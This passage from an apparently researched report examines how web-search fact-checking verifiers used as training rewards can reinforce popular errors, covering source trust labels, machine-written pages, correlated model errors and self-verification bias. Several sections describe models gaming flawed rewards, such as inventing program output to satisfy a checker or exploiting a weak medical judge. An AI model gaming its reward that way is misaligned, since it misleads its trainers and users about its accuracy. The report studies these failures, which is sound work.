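One claim was that ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, had removed thousands of gang members. Two pieces of evidence from ice.gov gave figures of 5,396 and 5,872. When these were labelled high-trust, the trained 4B model called the claim supported, with a confidence of 0.95. When they were labelled low-trust, it answered "not enough information", with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5, and requested a further search. A careful person might do the same on learning that the figures came from an unreliable site. It is harder to excuse the model for reversing a verdict, as it did on the claim that people had not practised social distancing at John Lewis's funeral. It called that claim supported when a Facebook page was labelled low-trust and refuted when the page was labelled high-trust, with a confidence of 0.95 both times. The claim was false, so the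 model gave the correct verdict when the page was wrongly labelled high-trust.

Telling the models to base the verdict on the evidence and not on the labels didn't help. Under those instructions, the trained 4B model changed 20.0% of its AVeriTeC verdicts. But the instructions also told it to ask for more evidence before committing to a verdict if it had only low-trust sources, and nearly all the changes were to or from "not enough information". Some of the increase may therefore come from the model following the instruction to ask for more evidence.

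### Why training made the larger model worse

GRPO raised the rate of changed verdicts for Qwen3-8B in all six combinations of collection and instructions, although the reward did not use trust labels. For Qwen3-4B, the effect was small, and the rate rose in some combinations and fell in others.

The training data may partly explain the increase in verdict changes. In the 311 training claims, every claim with a low-trust source was false, and every claim that was supported or undecided had only high-trust sources. A model could therefore earn reward by learning that a low-trust label means "refuted". But a model that had learned only this should have reversed more verdicts, and the 8B model's reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The whole increase came from switches to or from "not enough information". The model also gave that verdict more often overall after training, on 26% of claims instead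 of 16%, which may explain part of the increase. The experiment can't separate the effect of GRPO from the effect of this unusual set of claims.

Su and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a method they call trust-swap augmentation, which uses each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The correct verdict was the same both times, so a model that followed the labels would lose reward on one version. For the 4B model, the method reduced changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% on AVeriTeC without lowering accuracy, but the model's confidence still responded to the labels and the rate of reversals stayed the same.

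The fix had no detectable effect on the 8B model in any of the six combinations. On AVeriTeC the rate fell from 15.0% to 14.7%, well within the variation between training runs, and reversals rose slightly. The 8B model needed a quarter of the 4B model's learning rate to train stably but trained for the same 25 steps, so it may have learned too little from the swapped examples. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it.

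### Should a weak source change the verdict?

Su and colleagues give two reasons for not letting a source's label affect the verdict. The label comes from the software that prepares the evidence, so it may be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker. The model can also express doubts about a source through its confidence and its request for more evidence. They accept that other rules are defensible, such as giving no verdict when only low-trust sources are available.

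Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, argue that a model should take the credibility of documents into account when it generates an answer. They rate each document high, medium or low for relevance, reduce the rating if the document is old, and then use the source's reliability rating if that is lower. Ordinary models made limited use of these labels, so they trained models to rely on them, an approach they call credibility-aware generation. On a news quiz that mixed real articles with machine-written fakes, their version of Mistral-7B scored 0.613, while a standard version scored 0.315 with the same labels and 0.204 without them. But they had given every fake article a low source rating and every real one a high rating. The gain therefore shows how useful labels are when they are always right, unlike ratings of real websites.

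Ge and colleagues take a similar position for fact-checking. Their example is a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit France's national team over remarks by President Macron. The BBC contradicted the claim, while Iran's Mehr News Agency, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as untrustworthy, supported it. A verifier may not be able to tell from the text alone which page to believe, and a majority vote fails if misleading pages outnumber reliable ones. They tested three remedies: removing pages from low-rated sites, moving credible pages up the ranking, and giving the model a description of each source. They report that effective use of source credibility significantly improved performance.

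The CONFACT dataset may favour a distrustful approach, because 486 of its 611 claims are false and distrust is therefore often right. People can also mislabel sources. Human annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as misleading.

The two sides partly disagree about what a verdict means. For Su and colleagues, it describes the content of the evidence. Ge and colleagues turn each claim into a yes-or-no question about whether it is true, so the reliability of a source clearly matters. VeriScore's "supported" describes the evidence, but Meta uses it in its reward as if it meant that the claim is true. If a verdict only describes the pages, the system has to account for their reliability separately before it calculates the reward.

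### When every page is weak

The earlier eviction example can test both positions. The policy model writes ten days, but the state's code gives five. Suppose the search returns only a property manager's page, a forum thread and an unsigned explainer, which all give ten days and all have low labels.

Under Su and colleagues' proposed rule, the verifier would return "supported" with reduced confidence and request a further search. That would warn a human reader, but neither Meta's reward nor the Washington team's uses a confidence score or a search request, so the false claim would receive the same reward as if the statute had confirmed it. A laboratory could multiply the reward for each claim by the verifier's confidence, but the effect might be small. For AVeriTeC claims with low-trust sources and no high-trust ones, raising the sources' trust labels increased the trained 4B model's confidence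 by only 6 points on average. A further search might find the statute, or it might only find more explainers. TRUSTSWAP recorded the requests for more evidence but did not carry them out.

The methods that let credibility affect the answer also give different results. If the system removes low-rated pages, none are left and the verdict should be undecided, although GPT-4o sometimes guessed when it had no results. Moving credible pages up the ranking changes nothing, because all three pages have the same rating. *CrEst* (2025), a method that estimates a page's credibility from its agreement with the other retrieved pages, could rate these three highly because they agree. It isn't clear what a model trained by Pan and colleagues would do, since their news quiz always included at least one real article with a high source rating.

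The table compares two rules, one that lets the text decide the verdict and one that removes low-rated pages. It assumes that the verifier follows each rule correctly and that every page in the search results is low-rated.

| Answer and pages | The text decides | Low-rated pages removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say ten days (false) | Supported: earns credit from Meta's reward | Undecided: earns no credit |
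| Both say five days (true) | Supported: earns credit from Meta's reward | Undecided: earns no credit |
| Answer says five, pages say ten | Contradicted: the Washington reward is 0 | Undecided: no penalty from the Washington reward |
| Answer says ten, pages say five | Contradicted: the Washington reward is 0 | Undecided: no penalty from the Washington reward |

Removing weak pages prevents them from supporting a false claim or counting against a true one, but it also discards them when they are right. Which rule works better depends on how often low-rated pages are right about that kind of claim, and none of these studies measured that for medicine, law or finance. If the reward uses only the verdict, an undecided verdict seems safer when every page is weak, because the policy model would never receive a low confidence score. Neither rule justifies reversing the claim that tenants have ten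 days, because a low rating is a reason to doubt the claim but isn't evidence that it is false.

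## Checking model output against pages written by similar models

In the eviction example, all three weak pages gave tenants ten days. Their agreement would be evidence for that figure if three people had each read the state's code, but very little evidence if three site owners had asked the same language model. If the policy model is closely related to that model, the verifier is checking the claim against circular evidence, meaning evidence that has the same origin as the claim. Such evidence can reach a verifier in three ways.

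The page a verifier uses as evidence may have been written by a model similar to the one it is checking. For example, a property manager asks a chatbot for an article on eviction deadlines. The chatbot gives ten days, as the policy model does, because both learned from much the same web text. The verifier then finds the article and counts it as support for the policy model's answer.

The verifier may also have learned the same error. If ten days was the more common figure in its training data, it may accept the claim with only a vague page as evidence, or none.

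Finally, the verifier may retrieve text that the policy model itself wrote. This can happen when someone publishes an answer from an earlier version of the model, Google indexes it, and a later version repeats the claim. Software that detects machine-written text might flag this page or the property manager's article, but it can't show what a verifier learned in training.

### What a copy is worth

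Suppose that before searching, a reader thinks the ten-day claim has a 30% chance of being true. Each page that agrees with the claim has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader converts 30% to odds of 3 to 7 and doubles them for each independent page. Five independent pages multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, which gives 96 to 7, a probability of about 93%.

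If four of the five pages are copies of the fifth, they would exist whether or not the original was right, so they add no evidence. The odds double only once, to 6 to 7, or about 46%. The claim is still more likely to be false than true, even though the reader has five pages, as in the first case.

A page from a model that shares the policy model's error is even weaker evidence. If that model would write "ten days" whether or not that is the rule in the state's code, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 30%, however many such pages there are. A current copy of the code might have a ratio of 100, which alone would raise the probability to about 98%.

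The verifiers described earlier don't do this arithmetic. Under VeriScore's definitions, one supporting page counts for as much as five if nothing contradicts the claim. Copies can still do harm by taking up places among the ten results that a contradicting page might have filled. They can also sway the model that reads them. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, two social-media users with the same table outweighed a government body.

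### How many cited pages are machine-written

Machine-written text is now common on the web, but a verifier uses only the pages that a search returns. The closest measurement of those pages is the May 2026 audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos at Northwestern University. They submitted 712 English-language queries on health, politics and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some of the health queries are ones a medical verifier would have to handle, such as whether a person can take Zofran, an anti-nausea drug, with the laxative bisacodyl.

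The four engines cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them and ran it through the detector Pangram, which flagged about 16% as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure may be too low because it is 765 flagged pages as a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, apparently including those the researchers couldn't read.

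The detector also missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, though it wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts. If it missed the same proportion of machine-written pages among the citations, their true share would be about 23%. But leaving out the pages that the researchers couldn't read may push the share up, because many were PDFs, the usual format for guidelines and judgments.

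None of the queries concerned law or personal finance, although the collection that supplied the health and political queries covered both. The breakdown by topic is also unreliable. According to the text, environmental queries drew the highest share of machine-written pages, but the accompanying figures are 13.3% for the environment and 16.3% for health. The paper also swaps the numbers of health and political queries between passages, and its limitations section changes the overall share to "one in five".

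Most of the machine-written pages were scattered across many domains, and two thirds of the domains that had any had only one. A few sites appeared to publish only machine-written pages. Pangram flagged all 41 pages cited from biologyinsights.com and all 13 from medshun.com. It also flagged 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central, the archive of journal articles run by the US National Institutes of Health, so a respected site doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text. The audit did not check whether these pages were accurate.

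The share can be much higher on commercial subjects. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) used a different detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions, most of which compared products, brands or businesses. It flagged 38.9% of the pages as machine-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing agency mentioned earlier. They counted text of mixed human and machine origin as machine-written, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Northwestern ones. But a question about the best savings account is more like their questions than like one about climate policy.

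### The chance that one of ten results repeats an error

Suppose, as a simplification, that 16% of the search results a verifier retrieves are machine-written and that half of those repeat a particular false claim. Each result then has an 8% chance of repeating it (0.16 × 0.5), and the chance that at least one of ten results does so is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. If only 5% of the machine-written pages repeat the claim, the chance falls to 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 8%.

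Both repetition rates are assumptions, because nobody appears to have measured how often machine-written pages repeat a given policy model's errors. The table applies the same two rates to other measured shares.

| Share of results that are machine-written | If 5% of them repeat the error | If 50% of them repeat the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.3% (ChatGPT, Northwestern audit) | 4% | 31% |
| 16% (all four engines, Northwestern audit) | 8% | 57% |
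| 27.8% (Copilot, Northwestern audit) | 13% | 78% |
| 42.7% (ChatGPT, Graphite's questions, June 2026) | 19% | 91% |

This calculation leaves out human-written pages, which repeat errors too. Its least realistic assumption is that the ten results are independent. Suppose instead that a single model wrote all the machine-written pages, so that either all of them repeat the error or none do, with equal probability. If 16% of results are machine-written, the chance that at least one repeats the error falls from 57% to 41%, but the chance that two or more repeat it rises from 19% to 25%. Shared authorship would therefore make it easier to mislead a verifier that gives weight to repetition.

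### A fact-checking site that works like a verifier

Factually, one of the sites in the Northwestern audit, does almost the same job as a claim verifier. It publishes pages headed "Fact check", each answering a user's question. A language model turns the question into up to three searches, the software collects about nine of the top pages, and language models write an article from them. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that the homepage describes Factually as an "AI-powered research tool" and includes the lines "Is it perfect? No. Accuracy is hard." The four engines cited 28 of Factually's articles, all of which Pangram flagged. Copilot cited the site 21 times in its answers on politics.

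Two Factually articles from autumn 2025 illustrate the problem. During a protest at an immigration facility near Chicago, a federal agent hit a pastor in the head with a pepper ball. Fox News and other outlets reported the incident, and there was video of it. The pages that Factually's software collected didn't include this coverage. One article concluded that the available materials did not support the claim that this had happened, and the other concluded that no credible reporting in its materials identified such a pastor.

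Suppose a policy model correctly writes that an agent shot the pastor with a pepper ball, and the search returns one of these articles along with a news report. The article's reference to the available materials is easy to overlook, so the verifier may conclude that the article contradicts the claim. The claim would then earn no credit from Meta's reward, and the Washington reward for the whole answer could fall to 0.

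Without Factually, a verifier that missed the news coverage would have found nothing on the subject, and the Washington reward does not penalize an answer for that. Once Factually publishes the result of its own failed search, other systems can retrieve it as evidence against a true claim.

The same thing could happen after a regulator adds a warning to a drug label. Search snippets rarely showed new label wording in the tests by Walters and colleagues, so an automated fact-checker could easily miss the warning and publish an article denying it exists. The article's heading would probably match the policy model's claim more closely than the label does.

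Even an accurate Factually article adds little, because it restates pages that the verifier's own search may also return, so the verifier may get the same evidence twice. The verifier may still trust the article more because of its headings, since "fact check" in a title usually means that human fact-checkers wrote the page, and chat assistants cite them often. Two bad articles aren't enough to estimate the site's error rate, and there seems to be no published estimate.

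### When machine-written pages fill the results

Accurate machine-written pages can also displace the pages they draw on from the results a verifier sees. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated this process in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 general questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with human-checked answers, and gathered ten pages for each question through Google. To imitate a content farm, they used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to merge random selections of these pages into 20 new search-optimised articles per question. They then added the articles to the pool one at a time and recorded which pages reached the top ten.

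When 67% of the pool was machine-written, about 80% of the top ten results were too, both with BM25, a long-established method that matches words, and with a ranking system that used GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano then wrote the final answers from the top ten. These answers were 68% accurate before the researchers added any articles. After they had added all the articles, accuracy was still 68% with BM25 and was 70% with the other system.

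Yu and colleagues describe this state as "deceptively healthy", since the answers look fine while the variety of sources disappears. In their data, the machine-written articles agreed with the reference answer 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the original pages, which suggests that a verifier would have had slightly better evidence from the articles. But the gap may partly reflect coverage, because a page that never mentions the answer presumably counts as incorrect. An article merged from several pages has more chances to include the answer, which doesn't make it more reliable on the points it covers.

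Accuracy rose by less than two points with one ranking system and fell slightly with the other, even though most of the evidence had been replaced by pages that were correct more often. This would be expected if the articles only rearranged information from the ten original pages. It would also happen if GPT-5-nano could already answer most of the questions correctly with little help from the pages.

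In another test, the researchers had articles written without the original pages and then replaced key facts with plausible errors. At the same 67% level, BM25 gave these articles 19% of the places in the top ten. The GPT-5-nano ranking system gave them less than 0.1%, and the answers cited almost none of them. This is encouraging for verifiers, but a language model may have detected many of the planted errors because it had learned the correct facts in training. That would not help it detect an error it had learned instead.

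The experiment can't settle that point, because the models that wrote, ranked, answered and judged all belonged to the GPT-5 family. The researchers also did not select questions from medicine, law or finance. A content farm that asks a model to write from memory would produce different articles from one that merges ten pages from Google.

Some ranking systems may favour machine-written text for its style. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai and colleagues found that neural retrievers, models that rank passages by meaning instead of exact words, often placed machine-written passages above human-written ones with similar content.

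Newer work has narrowed that finding. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with machine-written versions of the same content. Five of the retrievers were trained on large sets of passages labelled relevant or irrelevant, and these favoured the machine-written versions on almost every collection. Weighted by rank, machine-written passages took 58–61% of their top five places on a collection of finance questions and 57–67% on questions about Covid-19. General-purpose retrievers varied much more, from 29% to 58% on the finance questions.

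Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for machine-written text to the training examples. The passages labelled relevant tended to be smoother and more predictable than the rest. Machine-written text tends to have the same qualities, so a retriever could learn to favour that style. Three other retrievers all came to favour machine-written text more after training on such examples. More predictable passages tended to score higher, but the correlation was only about 0.02 to 0.03, so predictability alone explains little.

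These results matter more for a laboratory choosing a retriever to search its own documents than for one relying on Google, because they don't show how Google ranks pages. Since both versions of each passage meant the same thing, the preference wouldn't by itself favour false claims, but it could push a guideline or a court's own summary below a machine-written paraphrase.

### Errors that different models share

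The repetition rates assumed earlier depend on how often different models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

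The 60% figure gives a rough check on the assumptions. For half of the machine-written pages to repeat the policy model's error, the models that wrote them would have to be wrong about 83% of the time when the policy model is wrong (0.83 × 0.60 = 0.50). That seems plausible for a popular misconception, but high for an ordinary slip. For 5% of the pages to repeat the error, that rate would only have to be about 8%. Open questions have many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice test, which should reduce agreement. Search has the opposite effect, because it selects pages whose wording resembles the claim.

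Models also make the same errors on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure probably overstates the agreement. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, every question that only one model missed counts as 100% agreement.

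A majority vote among all 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly on its own. If models with the same average accuracy had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. A few questions were unfair, for example because they referred to a document the models didn't have, and any group of models would fail these together.

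Suppose each of the 15 models wrote a web page on each of these questions. On roughly one question in six, the most common answer across the pages would be wrong, and nothing in the search results would show that the pages shared a weakness. The pages would probably contain bad references too, because only about half of the legal provisions the models cited in the written part of the test were correct.

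Forecasts, which financial pages often include, show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is about 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Even so, three machine-written pages with the same market forecast shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

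### When the verifier has learned the same error

In both training experiments described at the start, the verifier was a larger model from the same family as the policy model. The experiment at Meta used Llama models for both roles, and the one in Washington used Qwen3 models.

Kim and colleagues tested a similar arrangement without web search. They used the strongest model from each company as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. A wrong answer therefore passed whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and in some cases the overestimate was especially large for models from their own company.

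*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports on 12 models from four families that checked one another's solutions. The more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more often it accepted wrong ones. Verification worked better when the verifier came from another family.

The medical evidence comes from questions about images such as scans. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered these questions and then judged the answers in a new session, without being told which model had produced them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjustment for how readily each model accepted answers in general, all six had higher odds of accepting their own errors than those of the other models, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. If a model accepted half of the others' errors, odds 2.3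 times as high would mean accepting about 70% of its own.

Hiding the original answer didn't help much. When the models answered the question again without seeing the original answer, they made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of the cases they had got wrong.

The results in *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check references, are less clear about whether similarity between the checking model and the writing model matters. Three models, including GPT-5.1, caught between 66% and 73% of 90 fake references that GPT-5.1 had generated. They did better on fakes from every other source. GPT-5.1 showed no advantage in spotting its own fakes, but the other two models also found them hard. Convincing machine-written fakes may be difficult for any model to catch.

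None of these verifiers searched the web. Web search is supposed to solve this problem by supplying information that neither model produced, but it can do so only if the verifier uses that information. When Yao and colleagues' searches returned nothing, GPT-4o sometimes gave a verdict anyway, which it could base only on a guess or on what it already knew.

The same problem can occur when pages are vague. If the search in the pancreatic cancer example returned only advice about pancreatitis, a verifier that had learned to associate any pancreatic disease with a low-fat diet would probably be more likely to accept the false claim. The studies of shared errors make this plausible, but only an experiment with real search results would show how often it happens.

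### When the policy model's own text comes back

A model invented the *Varghese* opinion, which then reached Westlaw and Lexis through a judge's ruling. Model output can therefore reappear in a source that seems more credible than the model. Most machine-written answers spread more directly, from a chatbot to a blog or forum.

Druck and Smith simulated a model answering questions from pages that included articles it had written earlier. They gave the model a question and several web pages, asked for ten answers, had it expand one into an article, and put the article among the pages for the next round. In other versions they replaced every page at once, or added the articles to a searchable pool. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items, such as the same restaurants or products, or when every pair of answers they compared was a paraphrase. Across 1,528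 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse.

In one set of 101 questions, 3% had collapsed before the model saw any of its own articles. The figure was 23% after one of its articles replaced one of the original pages, and 29% when its articles replaced all the pages at once. The models cited their own articles more often than expected from how many of the pages were theirs, even after Druck and Smith allowed for the quality of the pages.

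The simulations make this outcome more likely than on the real web. In two of the three versions, the model always received its own article, and none of the versions added new human-written pages. The searchable pool was more realistic, but its collapse rate was still 77% for the same 101 questions.

Text written by the models being trained may already be online. Meta and the Washington team both started from openly released models, so anyone could have published those models' answers before training began. It is unknown whether any of that text reached the verifiers. An unreleased model's text can't be online at first, but the search results used to check its output may include text from an earlier version that learned from similar data.

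Druck and Smith deliberately left out questions with one correct answer, because identical answers to those are desirable. For a verifier, the danger is agreement on a wrong answer. In one simulation about popular Twitch streamers, a name that had appeared in half of the answers appeared in all of them after five rounds, while other common names disappeared. Nine repeated runs each ended with a different list, so which names remained depended largely on chance. A model that gives tenants ten days in half of its answers and five days in the rest could likewise settle on either figure.

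## How rewards based on weak pages teach popular errors

Suppose a policy model answers a tenant's question about an eviction notice eight times. Four answers give her ten days to respond, and four give her five, the figure in the state's code. Each answer makes 20 claims. Besides the deadline, the other 19 are the same in all eight answers, true and easy to confirm. The verifier's search doesn't find the state code and returns only weak pages that give ten days.

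VeriScore would label all 20 claims supported in an answer that says ten days, but only 19 in an answer that says five. The table shows how this affects the two rewards described earlier. The binary rewards are for the case where one of the stored passages says ten days and the verifier detects the contradiction.

| | Ten-day answers (false) | Five-day answers (true) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 20/21 = 0.952 | 19/21 = 0.905 |
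| Advantage after subtracting the group's average | +0.024 | −0.024 |
| Advantage after also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 |
| Binary reward | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage after subtracting the group's average | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Advantage after also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 |

Meta's variant of GRPO only subtracts the average, so answers with the false deadline get a small advantage of 0.024. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.024 here, so the advantage becomes 1. After this division, the advantage no longer reflects how small the difference was. The ten-day answers would get the same +1 if every claim in the five-day answers had failed. Chen and colleagues at Washington divide this way.

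In practice, the answers in a group also differ in their other claims. If those differences alone gave the rewards a standard deviation of 0.10, the ten-day answers would have an average advantage of about 0.23 after the division, instead of 1. With the binary reward, the deadline has no effect if every answer contradicts the passages somewhere else, because all eight then earn 0. A popular error therefore matters more once the model has stopped making its other mistakes.

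Chen and colleagues at Meta gave a bonus of 0.1 for beating a reference answer. That is about twice the gap between the two rewards, so it could raise the five-day answers above the ten-day ones. But the judge they used in training was the original model, which wrote its own answer before comparing. If its own answer also gives ten days, the bonus is more likely to go to the ten-day answers.

### Why shared errors don't cancel out

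A verifier can also make mistakes at random, for example by misreading a snippet. Suppose it has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each deadline. When training compares a correct five-day answer with a false ten-day one, the verifier scores the correct answer higher 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), the false one higher 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and both the same in the remaining 18%. Over many comparisons, training strongly favours the correct answer. If the mistake comes from the pages instead, the verifier scores the ten-day answer higher every time, and further comparisons strengthen the error.

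Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the mathematics of this for GRPO. They subtract both of the verifier's error rates from 1:

**J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)**

They then describe how p, the share of a model's answers to one question that are wrong, changes during training:

**dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²**

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero if J is above zero, stays the same if J is zero, and grows until wrong answers dominate if J is below zero. As long as J is above zero, random errors only slow the decline. On the eviction question, the verifier accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one, so J is −1. Under this formula, training would spread the false deadline as fast as training with a perfect verifier would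 have removed it.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model to write Python code, with artificial errors added to the verdicts. The model's accuracy changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. Accepting wrong code did more harm than rejecting correct code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections. With correct verdicts it scored 20.8.

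An average error rate can hide a negative J on particular questions. For example, a verifier might get 10% of its verdicts wrong across 1,000 questions. If the errors are random, J is 0.8 on every question and the model improves on all of them. If shared pages instead make the verifier always wrong on 100 questions, and it is always right on the other 900, the average J is still 0.8, but the model gets worse on those 100.

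A model can improve even when many of its rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe how Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the mathematics questions in a training set, so that wrong answers to those questions earned credit. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. This is probably because mathematics questions share methods, so what the model learns from the correctly rewarded questions also helps with the others. Legal deadlines are different, because nobody can work out one state's deadline from another's. Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Meta's own version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards.

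Both teams use a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Gupta and Joshi note that, with this penalty, the mix of answers should settle at an intermediate point. The false deadline would therefore become more common without necessarily replacing the true one.

### Experiments with faulty verifiers

Language models that act as verifiers can have high error rates even in mathematics, where questions have definite answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that one such verifier produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected). A simple rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. Cai and colleagues treat these errors as random and adjust the training to compensate.

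Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums with decimals and added random or patterned errors to a perfect checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting right answers in a common format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid the format. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like a program and then invent its output.

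The researchers explain the difference by how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tends to accompany correct answers. Writing "Certainly" does no harm, but writing imaginary code leads to wrong sums. If a harmful behaviour is already common in a model, rewarding it makes accuracy collapse.

By this reasoning, the false eviction deadline resembles "python", because the model already gives it in half of its answers and it is always wrong. But the collapse would affect only that fact, not the whole model. The general habit of repeating whatever appears on most pages is closer to "Certainly". The most common version of a fact is usually right, so training could reinforce the habit without reducing overall accuracy, and the reward might keep rising after accuracy stopped improving.

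In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang rewarded a model for its own mistakes, which is closer to rewarding a popular error that a model has already learned. They collected wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems, removed the 16.4% of problems with unsound labels, including answers that turned out to be right, and used the wrong answers to the remaining 12,769 problems as the answer key. The model trained on this key scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than one trained on correct answers. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct key because it already favoured the wrong answers, an effect Zhu and Kang call a "confirmation bias loop". They also tried one of Cai and colleagues' corrections on a key that was half wrong, but it brought no consistent improvement even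 though they supplied the true error rate.

The web is much more accurate than an answer key with every answer wrong. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the score fell by only about 1.5 points, which suggests that a mostly accurate set of pages would barely lower a model's average score.

The closest medical result in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from a study in which a language model judged answers against checklists of points. A weak judge produced 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on the medical checklists. During training, the share of newly credited points that the answers had not earned rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. The study shows that a model can learn to exploit a weak medical judge. It doesn't show that a model learns from weak pages, because the judges didn't rely on web searches.

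None of these experiments trained a model on weak web evidence in medicine, law or finance. The effect in those fields is therefore inferred from separate findings: weak pages reach verifiers, verifiers tend to accept claims that several pages repeat, and training reinforces what the verifier accepts. Most of the studies in the survey used mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same specialist questions, one with authoritative sources and one with ordinary search results, and compare them on questions with fixed answers.

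### Which errors are most exposed

This kind of reward reinforces an error if many pages repeat it and few contradict it. The audits described earlier suggest that four kinds of error meet this condition.

| Kind of error | Example | Why many pages repeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated advice | Last year's 401(k) limit given as this year's | It was right when the pages appeared |
| A rule without its conditions | An unmarried partner never has a financial claim, which is false in Scotland | It is roughly right for most of the pages' readers |
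| An overstated benefit | A best-selling supplement relieves constipation | Many of the publishers earn money from supplements |
| A folk belief | Everyone with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat | It sounds plausible, and few specialists write pages to deny it |

Omitting a rule's conditions may be the hardest error to prevent, because the reward favours it even when every page is accurate. Suppose a correct rule has three conditions, and each independently has an 80% chance of appearing in the snippets. VeriScore requires support for all three, so the full rule has about a 51% chance of passing (0.8³). A version with only one condition has an 80% chance, so the policy model gets a higher reward on average by leaving out the other two.

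Chen and colleagues at Washington saw something similar when they trained a model on a VeriScore reward. It wrote more superficial, general statements than the model trained on the binary reward. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares the quality of answers, its score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the model trained on the binary reward scored 53.9.

Overstated benefits are dangerous because most of the errors are in the same direction, as Copilot's were in the Tokyo study of supplements. Egashira and colleagues tested one-sided errors with a checker that accepted sums within a certain distance of the right answer. They then halved the accepted range, so that the checker accepted sums that were too high but not too low, or the reverse. The checker now accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the trained models did worse, especially the larger one. The researchers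 suggest that the models learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided reward. A policy model might likewise learn that supplements generally work, and apply this to products that weren't in its training questions.

Outdated advice is easier to correct than folk beliefs, at least in principle. Once enough publishers update their pages, a new round of training will reward the current figure, although models trained earlier will keep giving the old one. Folk beliefs don't go out of date in this way, and they probably appear many times in the policy model's original training text, which makes their case similar to the one Zhu and Kang created. Famous folk beliefs that lawyers and charities have corrected, such as the belief in common-law marriage in England, are less of a problem than minor ones.

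### How rejecting true claims teaches a model to leave them out

The problem in the eviction example gets worse if some answers omit the deadline. Such an answer has 19 claims, all supported, and earns 19/20, or 0.950. That is almost as much as a ten-day answer (0.952) and clearly more than a five-day one (0.905). If the search returns no page about the deadline, the false ten-day figure loses its support, and ten-day and five-day answers both earn 0.905. The answer that omits the deadline still earns 0.950, now the highest reward of the three.

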